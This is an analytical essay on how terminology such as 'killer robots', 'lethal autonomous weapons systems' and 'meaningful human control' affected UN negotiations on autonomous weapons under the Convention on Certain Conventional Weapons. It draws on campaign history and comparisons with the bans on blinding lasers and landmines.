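# How the naming of autonomous weapons shaped UN talks, and what it suggests for frontier AI

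## Background: the Geneva talks and the names in dispute

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years working out an international "instrument" on autonomous weapons, a word that leaves open whether the result will be legally binding.

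The participants have argued about vocabulary since the talks began. Campaigners speak of "killer robots", while the official documents use "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Delegations also disagree about what to call the part that people should keep in the use of force. Some want "meaningful human control", and others want a different term. Some observers think these choices shaped the talks, but others think the states with the most advanced weapons would have resisted new rules whatever the weapons were called.

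### What an autonomous weapon is

The usual example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself in the strike. Its targets are air-defence radars. Because these can move, an attacker often knows only roughly where a radar is, so a crew launches the Harpy towards an area instead of a point. When its seeker detects a radar signal that fits the kind of target it is meant to hit, the aircraft dives at the source and explodes. IAI's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

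People still choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, but nobody chooses the particular radar or the minute at which the weapon hits it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), defines autonomous weapons by the absence of those last two choices. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison explains that software compares sensor data with a stored "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle, and that a match triggers the strike. The user cannot be sure in advance that the matching shape will be a military vehicle and not a civilian car.

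The operators of a remotely piloted drone may be far from the battlefield, but they identify the target, control the weapon and decide to fire, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones. The Harpy's launch crew never chooses a specific target. Homing missiles are more like the Harpy because they also steer themselves, but a person directs each missile at a target, and it has only a short flight in which to find it. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* takes this distinction from the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

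The same object can still be both a "drone" and an "autonomous weapon", because the first term describes an aircraft and the second describes how it comes to attack a target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 loitering munitions, reports that manufacturers advertise most such weapons as needing an operator's approval before each strike. Bode and Watts do not think these weapons fit neatly into the autonomous category. They also caution that, although analysts widely regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, it remains unclear whether any military has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

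The category is also older and broader than its reputation suggests. Davison counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and includes air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A definition covering everything that fires on a sensor's signal would therefore include weapons many states already have, which gives those states a practical reason to care how the term is defined.

### The convention and its procedure

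The CCW exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a framework treaty that contains general provisions and separate protocols that contain the prohibitions. The five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States join each protocol separately. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but only 97 had accepted the protocol on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a new protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers matters most as a precedent because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon.

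The parties decide by consensus. *An Agenda for Action* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) cites a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One objection is therefore enough to block a decision. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The parties spent two days on procedure and held informal sessions behind closed doors for the remaining three.

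The CCW works by consensus, so a chair has to find words to which no delegation objects, and a dispute over a single adjective can hold up a whole document. Wording matters less in a body that votes, because a majority can adopt a text over the protests of states that dislike its terms.

Most of the drafting on autonomous weapons has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the parties decided to create in December 2016 and which has met since 2017. The group is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. It also works by consensus, and it reports to the parties, who meet each year and hold a larger review conference every five years. The chair's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation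 that accepts a phrase in March can therefore reopen it in September, after seeing the rest of the text.

### A short chronology

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the official steps up to 2025. The main dates, with the campaign's starting point and the events of 2026 added, are these:

- **November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic publish *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which calls for a pre-emptive ban.
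- **November 2013:** The CCW parties agree a mandate for an informal meeting of experts on LAWS.
- **2014 to 2016:** Three expert meetings take place, one each year.
- **December 2016:** The Fifth Review Conference decides to set up the GGE.
- **November 2017:** The GGE meets for the first time.
- **2019:** The parties endorse eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that IHL applies to these weapons.
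- **November 2023:** The parties instruct the GGE to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
- **2024:** The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, begins a series of drafts of those elements, the "rolling text".
- **4 September 2026:** The GGE adopts a set of elements by consensus, with a working characterisation of LAWS among them.
- **21 November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference launches two years of work to "elaborate" an instrument, after some states object to the word "negotiate".

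### Framing and constructive ambiguity

The idea of framing, from the study of politics and diplomacy, helps explain why anyone would fight over such words. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and certain responses seem natural. The Harpy can be framed in different ways without saying anything false. "Killer robot" emphasizes that a machine takes a life, which makes a ban look like the obvious answer. IAI calls it an "anti-radiation loitering munition", which emphasizes the radar and the military task. The obvious answer then seems to be checking that its users obey existing law.

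Constructive ambiguity means wording that negotiators leave vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. A good example is "instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The 2023 mandate expressly left that choice open, so states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted no new law could both agree to work on "elements of an instrument", and they did so for three years.

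Opinions differ on what vague wording achieves. Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew while the text's legal nature remained undecided. Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025, and a year later the count had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the final version did not fully reflect the progress made, but still judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. However, the lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), expects the questions that the characterisation left open to return in any future negotiation. Both views can be right, because vague wording may draw states into negotiations where they then have to argue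 about that wording.

### Four ways a name can affect a negotiation

The main argument for the name "killer robots", which campaigners have used in public since 2012, is that it can win attention. The first expert meeting, in May 2014, drew 87 countries. *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, a report on the meeting by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes the call for a pre-emptive ban as a central feature of the debate, but the coalition has an interest in showing its own influence. The name has lasted in the press, and when the Review Conference ended in November 2026, The New Indian Express used it in the headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

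The disputed name LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) can also set the scope of what delegates discuss. They can question whether a weapon that attacks radar equipment is "lethal" enough to belong in the talks, and whether one with an abort button is "autonomous" enough. The parties began work without settling these points. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, France and the United States said in 2014 that it was premature to formulate a definition. Five years later the British organisation Article 36 still found no widely shared understanding of what LAWS covered, and it made the same complaint about "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons" in *Targeting people* (2019).

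Other names state the standard that a weapon or its user must meet. Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. At the 2014 meeting, keeping such control over targeting and attack was the main point of common ground, according to *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. LAWS identifies the weapons without setting a standard, so delegations could in principle agree on which weapons they were discussing and still disagree on how much human involvement to demand. The drafts of 2024 to 2026 use a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates were still debating what it meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

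Finally, a name can describe the outcome its users want. In February 2023 the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. "Responsible military use" takes for granted that armed forces will use the technology and makes good conduct the goal. It also covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets. In *The story so far*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots calls the declaration "feeble" and ranks its commitments among the weakest that any state has proposed in UN discussions.

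A single phrase can serve more than one of these functions. "Stop Killer Robots" both draws attention to a subject and names the desired outcome, which suits a campaign but is awkward for a diplomat whose government has not decided what it wants. A name that works well at one stage may also work badly at another, because getting a subject onto the agenda takes a vivid phrase, while a treaty needs a term that lawyers can apply to a particular weapon.

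### The views that follow

Defenders of the name "killer robots" argue that diplomats have many weapons to worry about, and that without a phrase newspapers would print, they might not have taken up autonomous weapons until armies depended on them. Critics reply that the phrase drew attention to the wrong object, a humanoid machine of the future. Bode and Watts report that participants in the debate still commonly expect the problems to arrive in the near or medium term, although militaries have spent decades building sensor-based targeting into weapons. They do not blame the name for this.

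The official vocabulary is also disputed. Some argue that loose terms such as LAWS and "meaningful human control" let states with opposed policies keep talking until their positions had moved closer. Others argue that the same looseness let reluctant states spend a decade on definitions. Advocates of "responsible military use" would have preferred to widen the subject so that military powers had something they could sign. Their opponents fear that a wider subject leads to weaker rules.

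Human Rights Watch's 2022 analysis gives reasons to doubt the assumption, shared by all these positions, that the words made a difference, even though the organisation helped to make "killer robots" famous. It attributes the stalemate to the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to exclude outside groups, and does not list vocabulary as a cause. A government that opposes any new rules, as Russia did, has little to gain from better terminology.

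The views differ on whether the talks would have gone differently under other names. If names mattered, some delegations should have changed position when the wording changed and their military interests did not, whereas if interests decided the matter, the same states should have objected to one wording after another. The negotiating texts allow a partial check, as do earlier weapons bans and votes in the UN General Assembly, where a single objection cannot block a resolution. None of these is a clean test, because governments choose words to suit their interests, and a dispute over an adjective may really be about a weapons programme. Survey experiments avoid that problem by assigning labels to respondents at random, but they measure public opinion, not how delegations behave in Geneva.

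## The case that "killer robots" won attention for the issue

The campaigners' case rests on the claim that governments restrict weapons only under outside pressure. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote in the coalition's handbook for activists, Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), that governments "never take action without pressure from civil society". Creating that pressure takes press interest, social media and proof that the public agrees, and a short, alarming name helps with all three.

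Wareham's models were the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions. In both cases the CCW had failed to deal with the weapon, and NGOs and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere. Those campaigns could show the public people whom the weapons had maimed, but autonomous weapons had no such victims in 2012. Laura Boillot of Article 36 acknowledged this difficulty in an interview for *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019), a comparison of six disarmament campaigns by the political scientists Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Laura Breen. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* lists other handicaps, including the lack of a government willing to lead, competition from existing campaigns, and a subject too complex for a "simple, catchy message". A campaigner could reply that "stop killer robots" is such a message, and that it helped people to imagine a harm that had not yet happened.

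### How the subject reached the UN

The name "killer robots" is older than the campaign. The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began calling for an international code of conduct in the same year and wrote an article headed "March of the killer robots". A press briefing by Sharkey in August 2009 led to "dramatic coverage in the mainstream press", according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). Sharkey told the magazine that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the power to kill, not super-intelligent Terminators.

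A month later Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Their mission statement, reprinted in Altmann, Asaro and colleagues' *Armed military robots* (2013), does not contain the words "killer robots". It calls for urgent international discussion of "an arms control regime" for military robots, and says the discussion should consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, limiting remotely controlled ones and keeping nuclear weapons off both.

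Few people listened. The Register (2010), a technology news site, mocked Sharkey's "robofear concerns" and wrote that "nobody serious" had paid them any attention. Another early advocate recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that people "would mostly stare" at talk of banning killer robots. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC at first declined to take up the subject, which they considered "too science-fiction". Richard Moyes, a veteran of the campaign against cluster munitions, was interested as early as 2008 but could not persuade his organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, citing earlier research, report that no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda in the spring of 2011.

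The change came over the next two years. Moyes co-founded Article 36 in 2011. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC to discuss how autonomous weapons related to IHL, and in March Article 36 became the first international NGO to officially call for a ban, according to *Networks in Arms*, a blog post from the time. In October these three organisations and four others agreed to form a coalition, and in November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The report's press release, Human Rights Watch (2012), mainly used the term "fully autonomous weapons" and added that people sometimes called them "killer robots", the name in the report's subtitle.

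The coalition launched its campaign in London in April 2013, with a friendly robot handing out stickers outside Parliament. In a statement carried by RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said the public should reject such weapons as "repugnant to the public conscience". The phrase echoes the Martens clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Because the clause gave public opinion some legal relevance, campaigners had another reason to seek public support.

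In May 2013 the UN Human Rights Council debated a report by Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who wanted states to suspend work on what he called "lethal autonomous robots". The CCW decided in November to hold an expert meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, about a year after *Losing Humanity* and seven months after the campaign's launch. By then 44 countries had spoken publicly on the subject, and the coalition had grown to 45 NGOs in 22 countries, by Stop Killer Robots' count. After the experts met in May 2014, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had achieved its first goal.

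### Carpenter's account of gatekeepers

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, traces both the years of neglect and the sudden rise to a few large organisations. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she asked why norms existed against landmines and blinding lasers while campaigners gave little serious thought to depleted uranium or autonomous weapons. She argued that the best-connected organisations in a network act as gatekeepers and heavily influence which causes it takes up. In humanitarian disarmament, she identifies these gatekeepers as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. An academic or a small group can propose an issue, but other organisations tend to wait until a gatekeeper commits staff and money to it. They then join quickly, partly because they take the gatekeeper's decision as a sign that others will join too. If the gatekeeper declines,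 the issue usually makes no progress.

Carpenter published this while autonomous weapons were still one of her examples of a neglected issue, so what happened next was close to a test of the theory. As she described in *The Politics of Advocacy* in World Politics Review, other NGOs had almost entirely ignored ICRAC, but within a month of the Human Rights Watch report, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. By mid-May 2013, the campaign had 29 member organisations.

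Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that some NGOs matter more than others but dispute who followed whom. They point out that the September 2011 speech by the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, which Carpenter treats as a turning point, was hardly a call to action. Kellenberger said that nobody had yet weaponised such systems and that they might even reduce civilian casualties. Wareham told them that an internal memo on the subject circulated at Human Rights Watch from October 2011 "with no particular urgency". They believe Human Rights Watch acted after Article 36 called for a ban because it did not want a rival to define the issue. They also find that professional networks shaped the coalition, since seven of the eight groups on its first steering committee had worked in the landmine campaign or had leaders who did.

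Some of the dates fit this version poorly. Altmann and colleagues place Human Rights Watch's approach to ICRAC in February 2012, before Article 36 made its public call, although Moyes had already been discussing the subject with other NGOs. In this version, Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban while ICRAC wanted regulation, but ICRAC had put prohibition on its list in 2009. Competition may well have led Human Rights Watch to act sooner, but it was probably not the only reason the organization was interested.

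Neither account gives the name much of a role. Carpenter credits a powerful organisation's decision to back the issue, and her critics credit rivalry and old friendships among a small group of professionals. Wareham did tell Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, had coined "killer robots". Sparrow's and Sharkey's articles show that she had not. The error matters because it makes the name seem new in 2012, when only the backing was new.

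### Changing messages under one name

The campaign used positive language alongside the name "killer robots". Its 2019 handbook states the goal as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, then offers a "positive way of framing this goal", which is to "retain meaningful human control over weapons systems and the use of force". The 2020 edition, Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, repeats both statements word for word. Activists could therefore choose the alarming name when addressing the public and the positive phrase when meeting government officials.

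The phrase "meaningful human control" won more support among governments than the call for a ban. At the 2014 meeting, five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many more stressed the importance of meaningful human control, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to Sharkey. By early 2020, only 30 states were calling for a ban. The name "killer robots" may have brought governments to the talks, but it did not persuade most of them to support the ban it implied.

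The arguments behind the name also changed as the activists' network grew. According to Bahçecik's *Civil Society Responds to the AWS* (2019), activists first presented killer robots as a threat to international security and to civilians in armed conflict. Later they also described them as a new weapon of mass destruction that somebody could use against people in Western countries. Bahçecik warned that such discordant descriptions could make a broad coalition harder to build, but the coalition kept growing and adding themes. Its 2019 handbook has a chapter on gender and bias, and the 2020 edition adds one on intersectionality and racism.

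By November 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations. In its statement to the CCW's annual meeting, Stop Killer Robots (2024) said that weapons with worrying levels of autonomy were already in use and were contributing to "digital dehumanisation", roughly the reduction of people to data that machines then act on. The coalition's earlier message was about weapons that nobody had built yet, so a pre-emptive ban made sense. Digital dehumanisation is about how people are treated, and the idea applies more easily outside war. Concern about such uses was not entirely new, as Sharkey had warned in the 2019 handbook about police and private security forces using autonomous targeting.

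The name stayed in use through all these changes, which is a strength in a campaign tool. It also means that a listener can't tell much from "killer robots" about which argument the campaign is making.

### Separating the name from the backing

There is better evidence that the campaign put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda than that its name did. Sharkey was getting press coverage with the name by 2009, but no government took up the subject and the big NGOs stayed away. Once Human Rights Watch joined in, the issue reached the CCW in about a year. The name alone was not enough, and the new backing looks like the larger cause of the change in 2012.

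The name may still have mattered. Human Rights Watch might have had far less coverage for a report subtitled "the case against lethal autonomous weapons systems". If so, the coverage depended on both the name and the backing, and it makes little sense to divide the credit. A third influence was the directive on autonomous weapons that the US Department of Defense issued days after *Losing Humanity* came out. Altmann and colleagues write that the international debate "shifted into a new gear" at that point. Other governments would have had a published American policy to react to whatever the weapons were called.

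Armed drones are a useful comparison because large NGOs worked on them too. In *Targeting Drones*, Nylen (2021) analysed 300 advocacy documents and interviewed 38 people to find out why activists against drones never settled on a common message. Some groups wanted states to use drones lawfully, while others wanted a ban. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, the groups argued for more than a month without agreeing on a joint statement, partly because Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International hesitated to call the strike illegal. The involvement of such gatekeepers therefore does not guarantee a united campaign. But the drone groups disagreed about what to demand, and a better name would not have settled that. They were also campaigning on a weapon that the United States was already using, so the case is better evidence for the value of an agreed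 goal than for the value of a catchy phrase.

A closer match is the International Network on Explosive Weapons, a plainly named campaign that began in March 2011 and seeks to limit the use of bombs and shells in populated areas. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) sat on its steering committee and on that of the killer robots campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the network's membership at about 40 NGOs in 2019. The killer robots coalition passed that number within seven months of its launch. Because the two campaigns shared much of their backing, this is modest evidence that the name "killer robots" helped.

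Membership is a crude measure, though. Several members of the killer robots steering committee put little work into the campaign. In June 2017, for example, the website of WILPF's disarmament programme mentioned "killer robots" 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. The weapons also differ. Every army owns explosives, so governments would give up more by restricting them than by discussing a future weapon.

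A proper test would change only the name and keep the weapon, the demand and the organisation the same. Human Rights Watch has used both "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons", so a researcher could compare how many newspapers covered similar announcements under each name, then check whether governments spoke up sooner in countries with more coverage. Monthly press counts from 2007 to 2013 would also show whether interest was already rising before Human Rights Watch took up the issue. Carpenter and her critics were asking why organisations adopt a cause, which does not require such a comparison. Without that comparison, the campaigners can reasonably claim that the name helped a well-connected coalition get attention, but not that the UN would have ignored the same coalition under a duller name.

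## The case that "killer robots" misdescribed the problem

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer agree that campaigners put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. But they argue that the campaign took its strategy from earlier weapons bans, and that autonomy differs too much from landmines for the same strategy to work. In a comparison written in 2020, they count the name "killer robots" among the campaign's weak points. They are friendly critics, as Sauer belongs to ICRAC and had himself used the name in the title of Sauer (2016), *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban.

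### Why they chose lasers and landmines

Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel landmines, the two precedents most often cited in the debate. Campaigns against both weapons ended in a ban, but states negotiated the laser ban inside the CCW and the landmine ban outside it. The two weapons also had little in common, which made it easier to see which parts of a campaign's strategy depend on the weapon.

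For each case, the researchers examined the issue, the actors and the institution. The issue covers how activists described the weapon and which existing rules they tied it to. The researchers think a good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and fits norms the audience already accepts. The actors are the organisations and governments that joined and put pressure on others. The institution is the forum where states negotiated, including its rules on access and voting.

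The campaign against autonomous weapons had strong support from organisations, much like its predecessors. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, the backing of Human Rights Watch and close relations with the ICRC. Rosert and Sauer found its weaknesses in how it described the issue and in its plans for a forum.

### How lasers became "blinding" weapons

Armies in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers from the mid-1960s, using them to measure distances, guide munitions and train soldiers. A laser could also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, and the unprotected eyes of the crew were just as vulnerable.

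Diplomats first discussed the danger in the 1970s, when they grouped lasers under "future weapons". Napalm had already burned people, so a weapon that might exist one day seemed less urgent.

Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, this time treating lasers as a separate subject. The ICRC took up the cause in 1989 and held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It lobbied governments privately rather than shaming them in public. Some people thought it kinder to blind a soldier than to kill one. Supporters of a ban answered that the damage was permanent, that no prosthesis could help, and that people already knew and dreaded blindness, which gas had caused in the First World War. They could also appeal to IHL, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

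The name "blinding laser weapons" put the injury first and helped to separate the forbidden weapons from the many lasers that armies wanted to keep. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whereas Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently. States adopted the narrower version in Vienna in October 1995, so the ban did not cover a rangefinder that injured someone's eyes by accident.

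More than the name had changed since the 1970s. The technology had advanced, and some variants had reached the battlefield, which made the subject feel less futuristic. The ban was therefore less purely preventive than its reputation suggests. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) places it before the lasers "became fully operational", which is more exact than saying that nobody had used them. The United States had also switched from opposing a ban to leading the effort for one. The case shows that a familiar injury gave negotiators something to agree on, but not that they would have failed under another name.

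### Landmines and cluster munitions

Every army knew landmines, so nobody could dismiss them as science fiction. Their defenders considered them lawful, useful and mainly defensive, and campaigners had to change that reputation. They published data from field hospitals and photographs of survivors. They also described mines as weapons that "cannot distinguish between a soldier and an innocent civilian", a description that Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* quotes from earlier research. This connected mines to the principle of distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants.

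The definition also mattered, because governments could tell from the term "anti-personnel" which mines they had to give up. In the mid-1990s the CCW's parties had distinguished anti-personnel mines from anti-tank mines, and "dumb" mines from "smart" ones. The 1997 treaty banned all anti-personnel mines, including smart ones, but did not ban anti-tank mines.

Cluster munitions scatter small submunitions over an area, and some fail to explode. Campaigners compared the duds to landmines because both go on killing civilians after a conflict ends. The comparison gave the campaign a vividness that the technical term "cluster munitions" lacked. As Rosert and Sauer put it, campaigners grafted the new ban onto an existing stigma. States agreed to the ban in 2008.

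### Where autonomous weapons differ

The phrase "killer robots" was an attempt at a similarly simple message. Rosert and Sauer concede that it works with the press and the public, but journalists routinely illustrate it with the Terminator. That picture suggests that the weapons do not exist yet, which lets opponents of a ban call the talks premature. Rosert and Sauer see a warning in the laser case, where the label "future weapons" made the subject easy to postpone. The parallel is imperfect, because that label made lasers one item in a list, whereas the CCW's parties agreed to a separate meeting on autonomous weapons about a year after Human Rights Watch's first big report. The image may have helped governments put off new rules, but they still took up the subject.

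Their deeper objection is that autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, are not a category of object. An inspector can recognise a landmine and an army can destroy it, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can vary between tasks and over time. A loitering munition that waits for an operator's approval today might strike without it after a software change, and would look the same. Campaigners who want to make a weapon taboo need a clear line between what is forbidden and what is permitted, and a function that comes in degrees does not provide one.

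Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that this objection applies equally to the official term LAWS, which they kept using only to make their article easier to read. A sober name would therefore have improved the image but not solved the problem with the category.

Lasers suggest a partial solution. They too were a general technology with many harmless uses, so negotiators banned only weapons designed for one purpose. Autonomy has no characteristic injury that could define a similar ban, but the type of target might. Article 36 noted in 2019 a growing sense that the debate should focus on weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from December, calls for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban would use the distinction that worked for landmines, although a sensor's target profile is harder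 to inspect than a mine.

The campaign had no victims to show early on, and this was only partly a matter of time. Any kind of weapon can be autonomous, so the victims of autonomous weapons have the same wounds as the victims of other weapons. Rosert and Sauer found neither iconic photographs nor data on a crisis, and the campaign could not have obtained either by changing the name.

Finally, Rosert and Sauer question the campaign's main argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. They share the concern but see two problems with putting it first. Better technology might one day solve this problem, as opponents of a ban already argue. The argument also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians. States could then settle for allowing the weapons on the high seas, or wherever else they expect few civilians.

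They would put human dignity first. On this view, a machine that selects and kills a person treats the victim as a data point, whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian and however accurate the machine is. They respond to the objection that a dead person is dead either way by arguing that it matters whether a human being deliberately decided to kill. They think it matters even more to the society responsible, which could otherwise wage war without anyone carrying the moral burden.

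Critics complain that dignity is vague. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that some CCW states had taken up the argument, then asks what it means for a weapon to be incompatible with dignity. Rosert and Sauer answer that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, and that IHL relies on both. Their answer deals with the vagueness but leaves the harder question of how much human thought about a victim is enough, since artillery crews also kill people they never see.

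### Autonomy already in service

Bode and Huelss are more concerned with what the futuristic image hides than with the campaign's prospects. Militaries have been gradually adding automated and autonomous features to weapons. Bode and Huelss argue that if the public pictures a humanoid machine that may never arrive, it can miss how these features already affect the use of force.

They understand norms as shared ideas of what is appropriate, and think practice can create them without a treaty or debate. Their example is the armed drone, which made "targeted killing" seem acceptable to some states. The justifications states gave widened the disagreement over what the law allows. Similarly, armed forces could settle what counts as normal human involvement by using more and more autonomous functions while diplomats discuss a weapon of the future.

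The word "fully" can cause a similar problem. Some government experts dispute whether "fully" autonomous weapons exist or ever will, and Bode and Huelss say this sidesteps the gradual changes. Since "fully autonomous weapons" was the campaign's more sober term, replacing "killer robots" with it would have let opponents avoid the issue in the same way. Bode and Huelss see more promise in "meaningful human control", which moves attention from the machine to the people using it.

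The charge of futurism has since lost some force. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that concern was mounting over AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Russia and the United States still opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough. That objection applies even if the weapons are real, so correcting the image would not have removed it.

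### Replies to the critics

Campaigners can answer that they were already saying much of what the critics recommend. Goose (2014), in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, called delegating life-and-death decisions to machines an attack on human dignity. In May of that year, Human Rights Watch (2014) told CCW delegates that killer robots would threaten the principle of dignity, and that what "meaningful human control" means would be a good topic for their experts. By 2019 the coalition's treaty proposals included a positive duty of control, as Rosert and Sauer themselves note.

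Rosert and Sauer respond that dignity was present but rarely came first. As evidence, they cite ten possible guiding principles that the GGE listed in August 2018. Five were legal in nature and none mentioned dignity. When campaigners raised dignity, they often made a legal argument for it. Human Rights Watch, for example, derived respect for dignity from the "principles of humanity" in the Martens clause. Rosert and Sauer consider this worthwhile but fear that it invites another legal dispute, because lawyers disagree about the clause.

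One reply to the advice that campaigners should ask for a duty instead of a ban is that the two have the same effect. Docherty (2018), speaking for Human Rights Watch, called a requirement of meaningful human control "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that one could see them as two sides of the same coin, but maintains that they approach the issue differently. The difference matters most for definitions, because a ban has to identify the forbidden machines, whereas a duty can apply to anyone who uses force, with any weapon. But a duty that governs only use would not stop a state from building or selling a weapon that nobody could properly control.

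Rosert and Sauer also say that they cannot use their comparison of three cases to rank the causes of success or identify a sufficient combination of them. Both completed cases were successes, so the comparison includes no failed campaign that could show the effect of a poor name. The laser ban succeeded even though its campaign was less concerted than the other two. Great-power support could explain the outcome just as well as the description of the weapon does, although scholars disagree about whose support mattered. Rosert and Sauer emphasise the American change of position, while Carpenter, in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, credits Russia and the Soviet Union with much of the impetus behind earlier pre-emptive bans.

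### The advice after 2020

Rosert and Sauer drew three recommendations from their comparison: argue from dignity, seek a duty of human control, and stay in the CCW.

Campaigners have only partly taken up the dignity argument. The coalition's later theme of "digital dehumanisation" comes close to it. But shortly before the Review Conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) still appealed to civilian safety, warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The drafting also stayed close to existing law. The December 2025 text from the CCW GGE on LAWS forbade attacks on civilians and required users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Nobody can say whether a campaign built on dignity would have achieved more.

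Rosert and Sauer's recommendations also conflict. When they made the case for dignity in 2019, they conceded that it was not a crucial point of reference in the CCW, which deals with IHL, but argued that it would carry more weight elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly. They also thought it quite likely that the process would leave the CCW. A year later they recommended staying, so campaigners who followed both recommendations would have made their main argument in a forum where it was weak.

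The second recommendation has fared better. A duty of human control, in the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", became central to the drafts. By January 2026 the chair had moved it from the section on existing IHL to the one on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. However, when the GGE finished its work in September, Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to a United Nations transcript. In *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, published in the Spanish newspaper Público, Morales (2026) concluded that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them.

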